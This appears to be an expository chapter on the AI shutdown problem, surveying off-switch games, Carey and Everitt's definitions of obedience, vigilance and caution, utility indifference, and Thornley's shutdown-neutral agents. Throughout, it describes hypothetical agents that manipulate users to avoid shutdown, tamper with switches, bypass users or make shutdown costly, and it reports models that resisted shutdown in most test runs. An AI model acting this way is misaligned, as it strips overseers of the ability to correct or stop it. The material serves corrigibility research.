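The table shows the gain as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good. The last column is for a human who makes the wrong decision 10% of the time.

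| Probability that the action is good | Expected utility of acting at once | Gain from waiting for an informed human | Gain if she errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.10 |

Once the robot is certain, it gains nothing by waiting. When the human is fallible, waiting helps only if she is wrong less often than the robot's own best guess would be. In the first row, her decision is worth 0.4, the same as the pump controller's equally accurate gauge.

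The negative figures don't contradict Good's theorem that free information never hurts, because a robot that waits must also accept the human's decision. A robot that could hear her decision and then overrule it would lose nothing by listening, but it wouldn't be corrigible.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also work out the gain for a human who is more likely to make a mistake when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²,

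gain from waiting = σ² × E[responsiveness] − |μ| × P(correction)

Responsiveness is how steeply the probability that the human allows the action rises with the action's value. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if these corrections were random, as when lightning cuts the power. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has little uncertainty about what to do and an unreliable passenger, so both terms count against giving the child an off switch.

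A robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies does less for its user, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose among. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version in which the human first communicates her preferences. There too, the robot never disables the switch if she is fully rational. If she isn't, it leaves the switch alone only if it is somewhat uncertain.

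The incentive also disappears if the robot can learn what it needs in another way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with a second source of information might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Soares and colleagues had raised a related objection. If programmers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them, it might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The agent's uncertainty about what satisfies people doesn't make it accept correction, because the programmers' mistake is in the instruction, which it doesn't doubt.

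### When the machine has private information

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side information that the other lacks. In its main example, a user asks an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

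| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user can't tell which code she is approving. Approving is worth −1 on average with version 1.0 and +2 with version 2.0, so she approves only with version 2.0, and the expected payoff is 1.

The user and the assistant can do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. The expected payoff is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under this plan, which is the best joint plan, the assistant runs code without asking the user half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and the assistant shares her goals exactly.

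If the assistant's observation adds no information about the state to the user's, as with the pump's display and gauge, some optimal plan has the assistant always wait. If the user's observation adds none to the assistant's, some optimal plan has the assistant never wait.

Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a second example, her system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is equally likely to be type A or B.

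| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait for her approval, and the expected payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, it should run type A without asking and wait only with type B. She then knows that any code awaiting approval is type B, and she can refuse it on version 1.0, where it would do the most damage. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant bypasses her half the time.

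Garber and colleagues prove that better information can't lower the expected payoff of the best joint plan, but information that improves the payoff may still reduce human control. Communication has similar effects. If the assistant can report everything it has seen, it can always wait without lowering the expected payoff, but a limited increase in what it can report may make it wait less. They also consider a user who infers nothing from the assistant's waiting. Better information can leave such a user worse off, which could give the assistant a reason to keep her less informed.

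An agent with the right goal may therefore still bypass its user. If people want a guarantee that it will stop when asked, they have to require this separately.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define such a requirement using a causal influence diagram. Their example is a highly capable chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. It first decides whether to manipulate the user. The user then decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the chatbot decides how to respond. The diagram contains the path

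manipulation → request → response → shutdown → user's utility

Let H = 0 mean that the user requests shutdown, and let S = 0 mean that the chatbot and any other systems it has created shut down. Separating the chatbot's response from the shutdown covers cases where the chatbot tries to obey but can't, perhaps because it has started programs it no longer controls.

Suppose half of all users like the conversation and half dislike it. Continuing is worth +1 to the first group and −1 to the second, and shutdown is worth 0 to both. Without manipulation, users request shutdown exactly when they dislike the conversation, and manipulation reverses their requests.

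| Policy | User who likes it | User who dislikes it | Average utility | Shuts down under do(H=0) | Interventional dependence on the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect the user and obey | +1 | 0 | 0.5 | Always | 1 |
| Manipulate and obey | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | Always | 1 |
| Manipulate and invert | +1 | 0 | 0.5 | Never | 1 |
| Ignore the request | +1 | −1 | 0 | Never | 0 |
| Shut down at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | Always | 0 |

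*Obedience* means that the chatbot shuts down with certainty when someone sets the request by intervention:

P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1

High interventional dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for obedience. The chatbot that does the opposite of every request never obeys, although its behavior depends completely on what was requested. The one that shuts down at once obeys without its behavior depending on the request at all.

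Obedience isn't enough to protect the user, as the second row shows, because she also has to make the right request. Carey and Everitt call a human *vigilant* if she requests shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, shutdown would leave her better off on average than letting the agent continue with its policy. A vigilant human may also request shutdown when she doesn't need to. The agent must act so that she is vigilant, which the chatbot in the second row fails to do.

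An agent could still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the chatbot takes over a user's files, so that shutting it down would leave her with a utility of −2. If continuing the conversation would leave her with −1, a vigilant user would let it continue even though she dislikes it. Carey and Everitt therefore require *caution*, which means that shutting the agent down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0, where 0 is whatever level she considers neutral.

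They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. They prove that its policy is then *beneficial*, meaning that the human's expected utility is at least 0:

1. Divide the possible situations according to what the human can observe when she decides.
2. In some situations, the agent's policy would be worse for her than shutdown unless it shut down. Vigilance means that she requests shutdown, and obedience means that she gets it, so she does exactly as well as under shutdown.
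3. In every other situation, the policy is at least as good for her as shutdown.
4. Averaging over all situations, her expected utility is at least what she would get if the agent always shut down. Caution means that this is at least 0.

The guarantee is modest, since a chatbot that shuts down immediately also meets all three conditions. It also does not rule out every kind of manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human could let it continue because the cure outweighs the manipulation.

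Whether the conditions hold also depends on both the agent and the human. A chatbot may be shutdown instructable with an attentive user but not with a distracted one. The human must be vigilant with probability 1, which is difficult for anyone who supervises an agent all day.

### Requests that never come

The definition of obedience uses do(H=0) because observed behaviour can't show how an agent would respond to a request that never occurs. Suppose a chatbot is so persuasive that no user ever asks it to stop. Its log contains no disobedience, and P(S=0 | H=0) is undefined because H=0 has probability zero. As with the alarm that never lights, an obedient chatbot and a disobedient one would leave the same log.

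A log can also mislead when it contains many requests. Suppose users ask for shutdown only at midnight, when a timer turns the chatbot off anyway. Every request in the log precedes a shutdown, so P(S=0 | H=0) = 1, but a request at noon might have no effect.

Testers can instead make the request themselves. *ShutdownMod* (2026) adapts this idea to AI agents by inserting a shutdown request into recordings of earlier runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports 2026 results from Schlatter and colleagues, in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 complied with shutdown in 5% to 12% of runs when nobody had told them to allow it. With an explicit instruction to comply, the rates were 98% for o3, 100% for GPT-5 and 28% for Grok 4.

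### Manipulate and invert

The chatbot that manipulates users and then does the opposite of what they ask gives them an average utility of 0.5, the same as the one that respects and obeys them. The manipulative chatbot works out what each user wants and shuts down exactly when it should. Carey and Everitt call a policy like this *shutdown aligned*.

It even meets the definition of vigilance. A manipulated user who dislikes the conversation doesn't request shutdown, but the chatbot shuts down anyway. The two policies differ only in obedience, so one might ask why obedience matters if users do equally well without it.

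The difference appears if users change their minds. Suppose they come to care only about getting what they ask for, with a utility of +1 when the chatbot does as they say and −1 when it doesn't. The manipulating chatbot always does the opposite of what they say, so its users get −1. If it shut down at once, they would get 0 on average, because half of them ask it to shut down. The respectful chatbot gives them +1.

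Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2020 that the point of corrigibility is to avoid getting in people's way like this. Carey and Everitt turn his idea into a definition. A policy is *non-obstructive* over a range of changes in the human's values and behaviour if, after each change, she does at least as well with the policy as with immediate shutdown. They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive over all changes that leave her at least as vigilant as before.

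One direction follows from the first part of the earlier proof, because an obedient agent with a vigilant human always does at least as well as shutdown. For the other direction, suppose a policy would ignore a request in some situation, however unlikely a request is there. If the human comes to make a request in that situation and suffers an enormous loss when the agent ignores it, she is still vigilant but would have been better off with immediate shutdown. A similar argument covers a policy that fails to ensure vigilance.

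This explains why the definition of obedience allows no exceptions, even for requests that nobody currently makes. Non-obstruction doesn't require caution, though. It compares the policy only with shutdown, so an agent that has made shutdown disastrous can easily satisfy it.

Shutdown alignment has the practical advantage of not requiring a human to watch the agent constantly. But it relies on the agent being right about what people want, and a shutdown request is most useful when the agent is wrong about this.

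### Making an agent indifferent to the button

Before Carey and Everitt's definitions, researchers had proposed several objectives meant to make an agent corrigible. The simplest gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses a shutdown button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if someone does. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from normal operation. If the reward for shutting down is 3, it will try to prevent anyone from pressing the button. If the reward is 20, it will try to get someone to press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

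*Utility indifference*, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's that Soares and colleagues analyse, adjusts the reward so that the two cases are always equal. Let N be the normal utility, R the utility that rewards shutdown, and a the agent's first action. If someone presses the button, the agent receives R plus a correction:

correction = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[R | pressed, a]

The correction makes up for whatever the agent loses when someone presses the button. It doesn't depend on what the agent does after the press, so the agent still shuts down to maximise R. Before the press, the agent behaves as if it were sure nobody would press the button.

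Soares and colleagues show that this has two bad consequences. First, an agent that is sure nobody will press the button won't give up anything to keep the button working. For example, if it writes software for heavy construction machinery, it won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop on command.

Second, the agent can gain by "managing the news". Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility is 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. Then if the button is not pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so E[N | not pressed] rises to 10. The correction also gives the agent 10 when the arm presses the button, so it builds the arm.

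*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, replaces these conditional probabilities with interventions. The agent maximises

E[N | do(H=1)] + E[R | do(H=0)]

where H=1 means that there is no request. With the request set by intervention, the coin lands heads half the time whether or not there is an arm, so building one gains nothing. The agent also has to do well in the case where it receives a request, which gives it a reason to build machinery that stops. It has no instrumental control incentive on the request, because its actions can't affect a variable that someone else sets.

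However, an agent with no incentive to influence the request may still influence it as a side effect, so indifference does not ensure that the human overseer is well informed. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, the agent earns slightly more reward by manipulating its overseer, for a reason unrelated to shutdown. Both kinds of indifferent agent therefore manipulate her, and she sometimes fails to request a shutdown that she needs. The agent obeys every request she makes, but her expected utility is −0.25, compared with 0 if it had shut down at once.

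### Learning what the human wants

*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* gives the agent the human's utility as its objective but doesn't tell it what that utility is, so the agent has to infer it from what she does. In the off-switch game, a small example of this setup, the agent defers to the human. But the method can fail badly if the agent starts with wrong assumptions about how people behave.

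Carey and Everitt illustrate this with a user who has one of three preferences, numbered 0 to 2, and an agent that must choose the matching action. The agent can manipulate her into reporting the next number up, then subtract one to recover her real preference. If it is right about her reaction and manipulation brings a small benefit, this is the best policy, with an expected utility slightly above 2/3. If she reacts differently than the agent expects, its correction always gives the wrong answer, and her expected utility is −2/3. Leaving her alone and doing as she asks would give her 2/3 in either case.

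Carey and Everitt propose a more direct method, maximising reward subject to the constraints of obedience, vigilance and caution. This yields a shutdown instructable policy whenever one exists. But vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the human's true utility, and designers who could specify that utility correctly could tell the agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans and to prefer effects that people can reverse, but nobody has shown that these meet the constraints.

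### Ignoring the chance of shutdown

Thornley proposes training agents whose choices don't depend on the probability of shutdown at any given time. His proposal doesn't require the agents to understand people's values.

An agent's indifference about when it shuts down is usually fragile. If it is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one, then under ordinary assumptions, making the long run slightly better will lead the agent to prefer it, and perhaps to resist shutdown. Thornley avoids this by dropping the assumption that preferences are *complete*. His agents have preferences between runs of the same length but never between runs of different lengths, however much one of them improves.

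Thornley compares this to choosing ice cream. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though she prefers mint with chips to plain mint. He defines having no preference as choosing at random between two options.

Most real actions lead to runs of uncertain length. Under some further conditions, Thornley proves that his agents choose among such actions by the highest *sum* of expected utilities over the possible lengths, without weighting the lengths by their probabilities. He calls this *Neutrality+*. For example, suppose an agent can tamper with its off switch, which makes an early shutdown less likely but takes a little effort. The agent won't tamper, because the change in probability doesn't affect the sum and the effort lowers it.

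| | Leave the switch alone | Tamper with it |
|---|---|---|
| Utility if shutdown comes early | 10 | 9 |
| Utility if shutdown comes late | 100 | 99 |
| Probability of late shutdown | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary expected utility | 55 | 90 |
| Sum without the probabilities | 110 | 108 |

An ordinary agent tampers with the switch, while Thornley's agent leaves it alone because tampering lowers the utility at a given length. If tampering raised the utility by 1 at both lengths, Thornley's agent would tamper too. The agent doesn't need good values to leave the switch alone, since the figures could be numbers of paperclips made by an agent that cares about nothing else.

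A standard objection to incomplete preferences is that someone can lead the agent through a series of trades until it pays for something it could have had for free. The agent might therefore complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this loss by making a plan and sticking to it.

To train agents this way, researchers reduce the reward whenever an agent chooses a run length that it has already chosen more often than average. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as possible within it. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) showed that simple agents can learn this on a small grid.

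In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and a language model. On their grids, an agent collects coins before it shuts down and can press a button to delay the shutdown. They measured *neutrality*, the entropy (in bits) of the agent's choice of episode length, and *usefulness*, the average fraction of available coins it collected given that choice. On grids not seen in training, two versions of the agent trained with different algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness. They were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward, perhaps because random choices reduced overfitting. The language model, which chose among written descriptions of possible actions, scored 0.96 for neutrality and 1.0 for usefulness.

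A harder test is whether a trained model will give something up to change when it shuts down. According to a later summary of the work, *towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, training lowered the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Before training, influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half the prompts for both models, and afterward on at most 1%. The change is encouraging because the models had not trained on this kind of problem, but an average probability of 0.30 still falls well short of the proposal's aim.

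Thorstad doubts that agents need such unusual preferences. If people urgently ask an agent to stop, it should infer that continuing may be dangerous, much as the robot does in the off-switch game. It may also care about respecting the request itself. For example, Thorstad's dog drops what it finds on a walk when told to, even though it would rather eat it. This is a good reply if the agent cares enough about what people want, but Thornley intends his proposal as a third line of defence, for when developers have failed both to align an agent fully and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

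Thorstad also objects that the proposal makes agents less useful. On one of Cullen and colleagues' grids, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before the usual shutdown, or delay shutdown and collect one worth 4. An agent that always delays collects 4, while a perfectly neutral agent delays half the time and averages 3. Both score 1.0 for usefulness, because the measure includes only the coins available at the chosen length. If the second coin were worth 1,000, the neutral agent would still delay only half the time.

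Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, but note that an agent that always prefers the longer run is likely to resist shutdown. Thornley argues that less usefulness is lost outside such grids, where an agent can seldom choose exactly how long it runs and will follow Neutrality+ instead of choosing at random. Some is still lost. If a breakdown counts as a shutdown, the agent in the table would refuse to spend 1 on maintenance that made an early breakdown less likely, although its owner would usually want the maintenance done.
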